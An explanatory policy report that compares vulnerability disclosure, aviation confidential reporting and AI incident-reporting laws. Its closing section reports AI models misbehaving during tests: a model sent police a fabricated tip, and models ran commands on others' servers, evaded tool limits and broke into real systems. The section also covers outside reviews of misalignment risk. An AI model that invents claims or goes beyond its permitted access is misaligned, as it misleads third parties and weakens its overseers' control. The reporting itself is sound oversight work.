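Hundreds of organizations can assign CVE identifiers, but the program depends on a contract between the US government and MITRE, the nonprofit that runs it. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day with no replacement in place. CISA extended it by 11 months at the last moment. Without the program, software makers and customers would have had trouble telling whether two reports described the same flaw. Some of the program's board members responded by setting up a foundation to make the program less dependent on one government, and the EU opened its own database the following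 month.

The National Vulnerability Database fell behind after NIST sharply cut back its work on new entries in February 2024. The security company VulnCheck found that by May, more than 90 percent of the flaws added since the cutback still lacked the agency's analysis. NIST later returned to its earlier pace, but submissions rose 32 percent in 2024, so the backlog kept growing. Flaws in the backlog are public, so attackers can read about them, but a company's scanning software may not detect that its systems are affected. In August 2026 NIST asked for ideas on modernizing the database, as Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek describe in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*.

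Sometimes the maker hears about a flaw but doesn't recognize the danger. About 70 percent of websites use PHP, a free programming language. Researchers found several bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a team showed, with help from AI, that attackers could use them to take over websites (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). The team reported this privately to the foundation that maintains PHP.

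On October 20, PHP's maintainers announced two critical flaws and told users to prepare to install a patch (Greig, 2026, *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*). They released the patch the next day. Attacks began that same day, and government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline (Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*). But Whittaker judged that the response had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. The advance notice gave website owners time to prepare, although it also alerted attackers that something important was coming.

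Quintin (2026) writes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that PHP depends on a small number of volunteers, and argues that the corporations that rely on such software should contribute money and staff. Like the researchers who test unpopular ideas, these volunteers do the work and everyone else gets most of the benefit.

Patches also don't help people who never install them. According to the American review of Log4j, vulnerable copies were likely to remain in use for a decade or longer. PHP's maintainers no longer update older versions of the language, so websites still running them have to upgrade to get a fix.

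### Europe's narrower duty to report

On September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act began requiring manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report flaws that attackers have already used. Manufacturers must report a flaw only if there is reliable evidence of such an attack. They must also report severe security incidents that affect their products.

The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* requires a manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an attack, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The manufacturer sends all of these through a single EU platform, and they normally go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The national team then passes them to its counterparts in other countries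 where the product is on sale, though it can delay this in exceptional cases if sharing would create a security risk.

The EU requires an early warning sooner than China requires a report, but the EU's duty covers far fewer flaws. This narrower duty is less dangerous because each flaw on the platform is already known to at least one attacker. Scott and colleagues similarly argue that requiring reports of cyberattacks reveals less to new attackers than requiring reports of flaws that attackers have not yet found.

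A leak from the platform could still give many more attackers a flaw that only one criminal group may know about. In 2023, while the law was being negotiated, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that governments could misuse the reports for surveillance. The final law kept the 24-hour deadline but allowed national teams to delay sharing. The duty has applied for less than three months, so it is too early to say whether it has led to faster repairs.

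### When a company chose who would hear

By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It instead gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the aim as giving defenders an advantage before such abilities spread to people who might misuse them.

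This differs from ordinary disclosure because Anthropic also decided who could look for flaws. A company that uses the model on its own software finds the flaws itself, so it doesn't have to wait for a warning from another organization. This seems to have made repairs faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, according to Anthropic's first update in May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026).

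Progress was slower where Anthropic had to report flaws to other people. According to the May update, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and often rely on volunteers. The projects had patched 75 of them. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. They were also receiving many poor AI-generated reports from other people.

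By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real in those reviews | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the reported flaws. The outside companies had confirmed the flaws in only 1,862 of the reports. Anthropic may therefore have known of as many as 4,100 confirmed flaws that it had not reported, although other people had already reported some of them. Anthropic says it and its reviewers lack the capacity to report them all. A collection of this size would be valuable to an intelligence service, which is the reason Cary and Del Rosso had given for not creating a large shared database in the United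 States.

Delay also gives other people time to find the same flaws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Someone friendly probably found those flaws first, but an attacker could have. Among flaws that both the model and a maintainer had rated, the model rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 percent that serious. If maintainers are right, the model's ratings make it harder for them to decide what to fix first.

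The security expert Bruce Schneier objected that the public had to trust Anthropic's claims because Anthropic would not release the details (Schneier 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Publishing unfixed flaws would be dangerous. Anthropic has instead published a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, which lets outsiders check later that it did not change the details. But the fingerprints don't show whether Anthropic is reporting the most dangerous flaws first.

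Anthropic also chose which organizations got early access. All 11 named launch partners were American, and several, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so. In June it added about 150 organizations based in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose organizations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is sensible, but it gives a small software maker that supplies a few hospitals little chance of early access. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to this kind of work.

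The US government has also started to coordinate more of the work on software flaws. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a clearinghouse for these flaws with the voluntary cooperation of AI companies, and the White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the order gave a role to the director of the NSA, which also uses flaws for spying. For *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts told Geller (2026) that the government had promised too much but the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

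### Which design gets flaws fixed?

The systems differ most in who hears about a flaw before there is a fix.

| System | Who usually hears before a fix | What leads to a report | Main new risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated disclosure | The maker and people it asks for help | The finder's choice | The maker delays, or the finder sells the flaw |
| China's 2021 rules | The maker, the industry ministry and those it shares with | Discovery of a flaw | State hackers use the flaw |
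| EU rules | The maker, ENISA and national response teams | Evidence of an attack | A leak reaches more attackers |
| Project Glasswing, open-source flaws | Anthropic, its reviewers and the maintainers | Anthropic's choice | Unreported flaws accumulate at one company |

Of these designs, telling the maker first and setting a deadline probably speeds up repairs the most. The maker is usually the only one who can write the patch, and the deadline discourages delay. Makers took an average of nine days to release a patch in 2018 and 2019, according to the security company Mandiant. Cary and Del Rosso, who cite this figure, see little defensive value in copying China's rules because a government agency can do little to protect private networks in nine days. But nobody outside China knows how long makers there take, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

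China's rules create the clearest new risk, because a government that also carries out cyberattacks learns of unfixed flaws before any attacker is known to have found them. The United States creates a similar risk whenever an agency decides to keep a flaw secret. A central authority could reduce this risk by collecting only flaws that attackers already use, as the EU does, and by keeping the reports from its intelligence agencies.

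AI is making long periods of secrecy more dangerous. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now use public clues about a flaw to work out how to attack it before most users have a patch. If the weekly chance that an attacker finds a secret flaw rose from 1 to 10 percent, the chance over 90 days would rise from 12 to 75 percent. Makers would then need much shorter deadlines, but volunteers who are already asking for fewer reports can't meet them without more help. For much open-source software, paying people to write and test patches would now probably do more good than finding flaws faster.

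## What made confidential reporting work in aviation?

A warning about a misleading airport chart doesn't help attackers, so airlines can share it much more freely than researchers can share a software flaw. But pilots often discover such problems by making a mistake, and they can lose their licenses for admitting it. American aviation deals with this through confidential reporting, in which the organization that receives a report knows who sent it but removes the name before sharing it with anyone else.

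### One trap, two crews

On December 1, 1974, strong crosswinds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and TWA Flight 514 diverted to nearby Dulles. According to the federal investigators' report, *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (NTSB, 1975), a controller cleared the flight for its approach 44 miles from the airport without giving a minimum altitude. The captain saw on his chart that a nearby part of the route had a minimum of 3,400 feet, but he took the clearance to mean that he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, the altitude for a later stage of the approach. The aircraft hit a mountain at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

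NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) recounts that six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. The crew reported it through a program United had recently started, which let its pilots report safety problems anonymously and without punishment. A company representative then spoke to FAA staff at Dulles and understood that controllers would from then on give this clearance about 30 miles out and watch the flights on radar when they had time. United also warned its own pilots. It made no formal recommendation to the FAA because the pilots it consulted had all read the chart correctly. There was also no system for warning other airlines.

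The FAA had also received broader warnings. The Air Force questioned the approach procedures in 1967, and in July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the FAA that the confusion over clearances could be disastrous. That December, the FAA cautioned controllers in an internal notice. It planned to add the instructions to their handbooks and canceled the notice the following June. After the crash, FAA witnesses said they had not known that pilots might misunderstand the clearance. The investigators found that the evidence did not support this claim, according to US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*.

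United's warning had not reached other airlines, and the FAA had not resolved a problem it had heard about for years. Witnesses at the inquiry added that pilots and controllers kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment. The witnesses asked for a reporting system that offered immunity from punishment. Such a system could reduce fear and help people share warnings, but it could not force the FAA to act.

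### What happens to a report

The FAA announced a reporting program in May 1975 but soon handed the reports to NASA. It had recognized that people wouldn't trust the program because the FAA could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA. NASA does aviation research but can't fine a pilot or suspend a license. It has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 15, 1976, while the FAA pays for it and grants the immunity. NASA staffs it with experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, who may not hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

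A pilot who misunderstands an instruction and descends too low without causing harm can report it online or on paper. The form has a separate strip for her name and contact details. Two analysts read the report within five working days and may phone her with questions, which they could not do if the report were anonymous. NASA then returns the strip to her with a time stamp and keeps no copy. It removes other identifying details from the report and eventually destroys the original report. In the public database, her airport may appear as "ZZZ".

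The returned strip also protects her, because she can use it to prove that she reported. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) bars the agency from using her report to punish her, but the agency can still act if it learns of the violation in another way, such as from radar. Even then, it will not fine her or suspend her license if she can prove that she reported within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it. The violation must also have been inadvertent, must not suggest that she is unfit to fly, and must be her first in five years. The FAA may still record that she broke a rule.

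This reverses the mine manager's calculation from the beginning of the report. Suppose the pilot has a 20 percent chance of being caught and a suspension would cost her $15,000. Staying silent has an expected cost of $3,000, while reporting takes her half an hour and removes the risk of suspension. She benefits from reporting even if she cares nothing about other pilots.

| What the report describes | Where it goes | Protection for the reporter |
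|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake or a hazard | NASA, which removes the names before sharing it | No fine or suspension, if the conditions above are met |
| A deliberate violation that is not a crime | NASA, which removes the names before sharing it | The FAA can't use the report, but can punish the violation on other evidence |
| An accident | The FAA and the accident investigators, with names | None |
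| A crime | The FAA and the Justice Department, with names | None |

Early results suggest that pilots and controllers trusted NASA and did not use its reporting system on a large scale to escape punishment. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) records 1,464 reports in the first three months, and about 99 percent of the reporters gave their names. During that time, the FAA asked NASA 169 times whether it had a report about an incident that might lead to a penalty, and NASA had one in 16 cases. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

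### What the reports changed

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*. The trade publication AIN (2025) reported an average of about 11,000 a month in 2025, equivalent to about 132,000 a year.

Most reports reach NASA through an employer. Taiwanese accident investigators 任 and 楊 (2017) found that 75 percent came from reporting programs at more than 200 aviation companies, 8 percent came from a program for air traffic controllers, and only 17 percent went straight to NASA (*參加「國際飛安自願報告系統2016年會」出國報告*, a report on an international meeting in Tianjin). Most reporters therefore have to trust their own company's program as well as NASA.

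When analysts see a hazard that someone should fix, they alert the organization responsible. From 2014 to 2023 they sent about one alert for every 600 reports. After one alert, Los Angeles airport enlarged and moved a painted "X" that marked closed pavement. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts showed different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting, and it arranged a correction. General Aviation News (2019) describes how Salt Lake City's airport discovered that some of its documents left out an island between taxiways.

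NASA can't order anyone to make these changes. In the first three months it sent 130 alerts and received 108 replies. In 51 cases someone had taken or promised new action, and in another 19 the work had begun before the alert arrived. Between 2006 and 2015, only 42 percent of alerts received a reply, according to 任 and 楊. An organization may fix a problem without replying, so NASA often can't tell whether anyone has acted.

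The reports have also influenced national rules. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) credits them with contributing considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from nonessential activities during critical parts of a flight. NASA is judging its own program, and it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented. There is good evidence that the reports changed charts, markings and procedures, but it can't show how much of the fall in airline accidents the reports caused.

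Pilots can also see that people read their reports. NASA's monthly newsletter, which prints extracts from them, gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. 任 and 楊 found that Southwest Airlines has asked NASA for past reports about an airport before opening a route there and used them to prepare its crews.

### Why more reports may not mean more danger

Voluntary reports can show that a hazard exists but not how often it occurs. Suppose pilots misread a chart 1,000 times in one year and report 5 percent of those errors, or 50. The next year, they misread it 500 times but report 12 percent. The number of reports rises to 60 even though errors fell by half.

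The number of reports can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. NASA received 39 percent fewer in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. When reports to a program run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation declined in 2025, the foundation said that safety might have improved or employees might have been reporting less, according to AIN. The FAA warns that people also misjudge what happened to them. Experienced pilots' estimates of how far they dropped in turbulence, for example, often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. The agency therefore advises against using ASRS to measure trends but considers it very effective for finding hazards that need further study.

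### Separate jobs and separate channels

Authorities need sources other than confidential reports to count accidents, so countries run both mandatory and confidential reporting systems. *How can a State implement an effective voluntary confidential reporting system?*, guidance from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, treats confidential reports as a supplement to mandatory ones. International standards require governments to have both.

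A duty to report works well for accidents because they are hard to hide. It works less well for near misses, which crews can easily conceal and are unlikely to report without protection. A confidential report can also explain why a pilot made a mistake, which a flight recorder can't. ASRS excludes accidents and crimes so that nobody can escape responsibility for a crash by filing a report. This arrangement matches Wei and Heim's advice to separate learning from punishment.

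American aviation also separates operators, regulators and investigators. Airlines fly the aircraft, the FAA regulates them, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. This mattered after TWA 514 because the FAA also employs the air traffic controllers, so an FAA inquiry would have had to judge the agency's own procedures and its handling of earlier warnings. The NTSB named the FAA's failure to act as a contributing factor and sent it 14 recommendations. It could not order the FAA to follow them, but it could publish its criticism. The separation between regulator and industry can still weaken, as it did when Boeing employees checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf.

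### How China's airlines became safer

Chinese airlines had a poor safety record in the early 1990s. In 1994 a Soviet-built airliner broke up near Xi'an after a maintenance error, killing all 160 people on board. Airlines later replaced Soviet aircraft with Western ones, and the regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), adopted international standards and worked with foreign manufacturers and regulators on training. After a crash at Yichun killed 44 people in August 2010, no Chinese passenger airline had another fatal crash until March 2022. This record is more believable than the official figures for mine deaths because an airliner crash is much harder to hide than a mining accident.

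China also has a confidential scheme, the Sino Confidential Aviation Safety System, which began in 2004. According to 任 and 楊, the regulator pays for it and the Civil Aviation University of China runs it and publishes a quarterly bulletin. This resembles the American arrangement, but the university belongs to the regulator, so it is less independent than NASA as a recipient of reports. China was also not on 任 and 楊's list of countries that had promised legal immunity to people who used their schemes.

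Chinese airlines have offered some protection themselves. One airline told the Tianjin meeting that crews who promptly reported an abnormal event would receive its lightest penalty or none, while crews it caught later would be punished more heavily. It also rewarded useful reports. Voluntary reports at the airline had at least doubled each year for five years, to more than 5,000 in 2015. Employees had probably become more willing to report, since it is very unlikely that the airline's flights became twice as dangerous every year.

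The mandatory channel is more centralized. The transport ministry's (交通运输部) 2016 rules on aviation safety information, *民用航空安全信息管理规定*, cover accidents and lesser events and put the CAAC in charge of the information nationwide. The regulator has also built a national station to collect flight-recorder data from airlines, so it depends less on what crews choose to report. But some of the old incentives remain. One airline at the Tianjin meeting based its accident targets on a safety agreement with the regulator, and managers at another signed annual agreements with specific targets. Like the death ceilings, such targets give managers a reason to underreport.

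It is hard to say how much the confidential scheme contributed to safety, because aircraft, training and regulation improved during the same period. China's record does show that a country can make flying very safe without a free press or competitive elections.

### Flight 5735

On March 21, 2022, a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 dived from 29,000 feet into a hillside in Guangxi, killing all 132 people on board. Both recorders survived, according to *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Midflight Fuel Cutoff* (Insurance Journal, 2026). Two months after the crash, the CAAC urged frontline staff to "dare to be a safety 'whistle blower'" (Thomas, 2022, *China seeks airline whistleblowers to highlight safety breaches*) and asked them to take their concerns to their airlines.

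The regulator has been much less open about the crash itself. Chinese investigators said early on that they had found nothing wrong with the aircraft, which was what other airlines flying the same model most urgently needed to know. But as of May 2026, the CAAC had not published a final report, according to AVweb's *NTSB Data Points To Fuel Cutoff In Deadly China Eastern 737 Crash*. Bloomberg (2026) reported that the authorities cited national security.

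The public learned more that month from the U.S. NTSB, which had analyzed the recorder data because the aircraft was American-made and released its analysis in response to a public-records request. Someone had moved both engines' fuel switches to "off" almost simultaneously during level flight. *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* (Chen and Broderick) reports that the analysis found no technical fault that would explain the crash. The data also suggest a struggle in the cockpit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026). The data point strongly to a deliberate act, but they don't show who did it or why, and the NTSB has not assigned a cause.

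Investigators in any country might be slow to blame a pilot. India had not published a final report on the 2025 Air India crash by May 2026 either, though less than a year had passed. But Indian investigators disclosed within about a month that the fuel switches had moved, while China had still not disclosed the same about its own crash after four years. In China, the regulator leads the investigation, so it is reporting on a state-owned airline that it was supposed to supervise.

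### What depends on courts, unions and the press

United's experience in 1974 suggests that protecting reporters is necessary but not enough. The crew spoke up because the airline had promised not to punish them, yet the warning did not reach TWA. A recipient that served the whole industry could have passed it on. 任 and 楊 found that schemes run by a neutral body and funded by the regulator or the airlines generally collected reports more easily than schemes run by accident investigators. They attribute this to greater trust, stronger backing for immunity and secure staffing. The schemes also differ in the size of the industry they serve, so the comparison is only suggestive.

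A government can set up such a body without becoming more democratic and can protect reporters without relying entirely on courts. Britain's scheme has operated since 1982, and 任 and 楊 found that its immunity rested on a promise from the regulator, not a statute. A regulator that wants more reports has good reason to keep its promise, because pilots would hear about a single betrayal and might stop reporting.

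Courts and unions matter more when the regulator would gain from breaking its promise. American regulations forbid the FAA to use ASRS reports as evidence against the people who sent them, and a pilot can challenge a penalty in court. Judges have also had to decide what counts as an "inadvertent" violation, according to Rotor & Wing International. Unions have supported ASRS since its early days, and they can take part in the airline programs that supply most of its reports. China's official unions answer to the Communist Party, so a Chinese pilot has less help against a regulator that breaks its promise. A law like China's 2025 safe harbor for disease reports would help only if someone could enforce it against the authorities.

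The press and public-records laws matter most when a warning embarrasses the government. A confidential report about a badly painted taxiway threatens no senior official, so even a secretive government has little reason to suppress it. An independent board published the findings on TWA 514 within a year, even though they embarrassed the FAA. The recorder data from Flight 5735 became public only because a second government had a copy and a public-records law that let people request it.

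## How do American and European AI labs report incidents?

When an AI model misbehaves in a test, the company that built it often has the only record, whereas a second copy of the Flight 5735 record existed abroad. The company's record may also be hard to find among millions of others. What outsiders learn therefore depends heavily on what the company looks for and what it is required to report.

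### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the first American state law of its kind, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of the most capable, or "frontier", AI models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

Both laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define identically, according to Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. There are four kinds:

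- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do at least $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack largely on its own, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

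Only the deception category includes events that did no harm, so these laws don't cover most near misses, which supply much of the safety information in other industries.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". These include a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets reporting deadlines. Developers that have not signed, such as Meta, must show by other means that they comply with the Act. The rules normally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

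| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; outside audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
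| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| What others can see | Other officials may receive reports; an anonymized annual summary | The department decides which agencies see reports | Redacted audit reports | Reports are confidential |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Similar to California's | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
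| Protection for staff who speak up | Yes, for reports to certain officials and colleagues | None in the act | Yes, possibly including reports to the press | Yes, under EU whistleblower law |

The Code of Practice allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The investigation can continue after the first report, with updates due at least every four weeks.

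The EU could fine a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue up to $300 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million per violation. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost the company $20 million in lost sales. Even if it were certain to pay California's fine, it would save $19 million by not reporting, unless it also lost customers when the incident became public. The American laws therefore depend partly on companies' fear of how journalists and customers would react if they found out.

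California exempts AI incident reports from its public-records law, so a group like the Sunshine Project, which exposed the infections at Texas A&M, could not obtain them through a records request. The state's emergency office must produce an anonymized summary each year, but the first is not due until 2027. Most of what the public knows about AI incidents so far therefore comes from companies, outside evaluators and journalists rather than official figures.

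The state laws may not last either. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for federal legislation to override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, described an unsolved murder and had a tip form, which the model filled in. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had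 told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid filling in forms.

The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first heard about it when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. They then found a copy in the site's records, where nobody had had a reason to look for it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

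Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described this case and others. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that was behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organizations because they had asked it not to and because naming them might expose weaknesses in their systems.

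Probably none of the laws would have compelled Anthropic to report the tip:

| Law | Would it have required a report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not | Nobody was hurt, and the model misled the police, not its developer |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | No | Neither was in effect, and New York's definition matches California's |
| EU rules | Probably not | The tip did no serious harm |

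Haiku 4.5 may not count as a frontier model, since it is one of Anthropic's smaller models. California encourages but does not require developers to report critical incidents with models below the frontier threshold.

Some of the other behavior in Anthropic's account comes closer to the legal definitions. Bypassing a tool's limits might fall into California's fourth category, but only if the model did so by deceiving Anthropic in a way that showed a materially higher risk. Running commands on someone else's server might count as a cybersecurity breach in Europe, but only if it was serious. In each case, the developer is the first to decide whether the event meets the definition. If it decides the event was minor, it will not send the authorities a report they could use to challenge that decision.

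California's 15-day reporting period also begins only when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour period will begin when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to postpone the deadline with a long investigation. But neither period begins before the developer reads the evidence.

If a company searches its test records every 90 days, an incident will go unnoticed for 45 days on average. With a 15-day reporting deadline that starts when the company finds the incident, the authorities may not hear about it for 60 days. Cutting the deadline to 72 hours reduces this to 48 days. Searching every week and keeping the 15-day deadline reduces it to about 19. Thailand's three-hour deadline for reporting dangerous diseases also doesn't shorten the time it takes to find a case.

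### Searching millions of records

Anthropic found its more serious incidents by searching old records. On July 30, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

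The company had searched about 141,000 test records to find these cases, but it had overlooked a set of records from tests that also had internet access. It noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The overlooked records contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. An initial scan of about 481 million records flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

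The January break-in therefore went unnoticed for about seven months. It came to light because an outside organization, METR, was going to look at the records, though METR did not have to find the incident itself. The larger search is reassuring, but an AI model that reviews the actions of closely related models may share their blind spots, much like screeners who rely on the same source. Finding four known cases again shows that the method can detect incidents of that kind, but it is weaker evidence that the method can detect kinds nobody has recognized yet.

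In California, where many of the leading developers are based, even these break-ins would probably not have counted as critical safety incidents, which developers must report. Nobody is known to have been hurt, the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, and the models had been told that the systems were simulated, so they had no obvious need to deceive Anthropic. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, although it is unclear how the AI Office would treat an accidental break-in during a test.

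A government tester, the UK AI Security Institute, reported another incident itself. It was testing the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, which was its usual practice at the time. It published its findings on August 4, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. Because the institute had run the tests, it had its own records and did not have to wait for Anthropic to notice or disclose the incident.

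### What METR saw and the public did not

On August 14, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models between February and July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also discovered that one of its safeguards had had a gap for 11 months.

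METR read a fuller, internal version. In October it published an assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them more pessimistic about Anthropic's oversight of its models.

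The review relied entirely on the internal report, so METR could assess Anthropic's reasoning but could not look for evidence the company had left out. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes in response to its comments. This counts in Anthropic's favor, since the review was critical. But if the company had vetoed the review, readers might not have known it existed.

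METR had much more access for its next two assessments, both published on November 5. They examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, since a speedup could bring dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also said the models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

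The public could not check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

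*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one difference between the public and private versions that became known, which concerns how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false. But a reader could easily have concluded that the figure was well below two, and only someone with the private version could have known otherwise.

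Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. It said that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such an arrangement could not work, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the industry and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. The later reviews weaken the objection about closeness, since METR published conclusions that Anthropic probably did not welcome. The objection about authority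 remains, because a developer can end a voluntary evaluation, while a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor who finds a problem.

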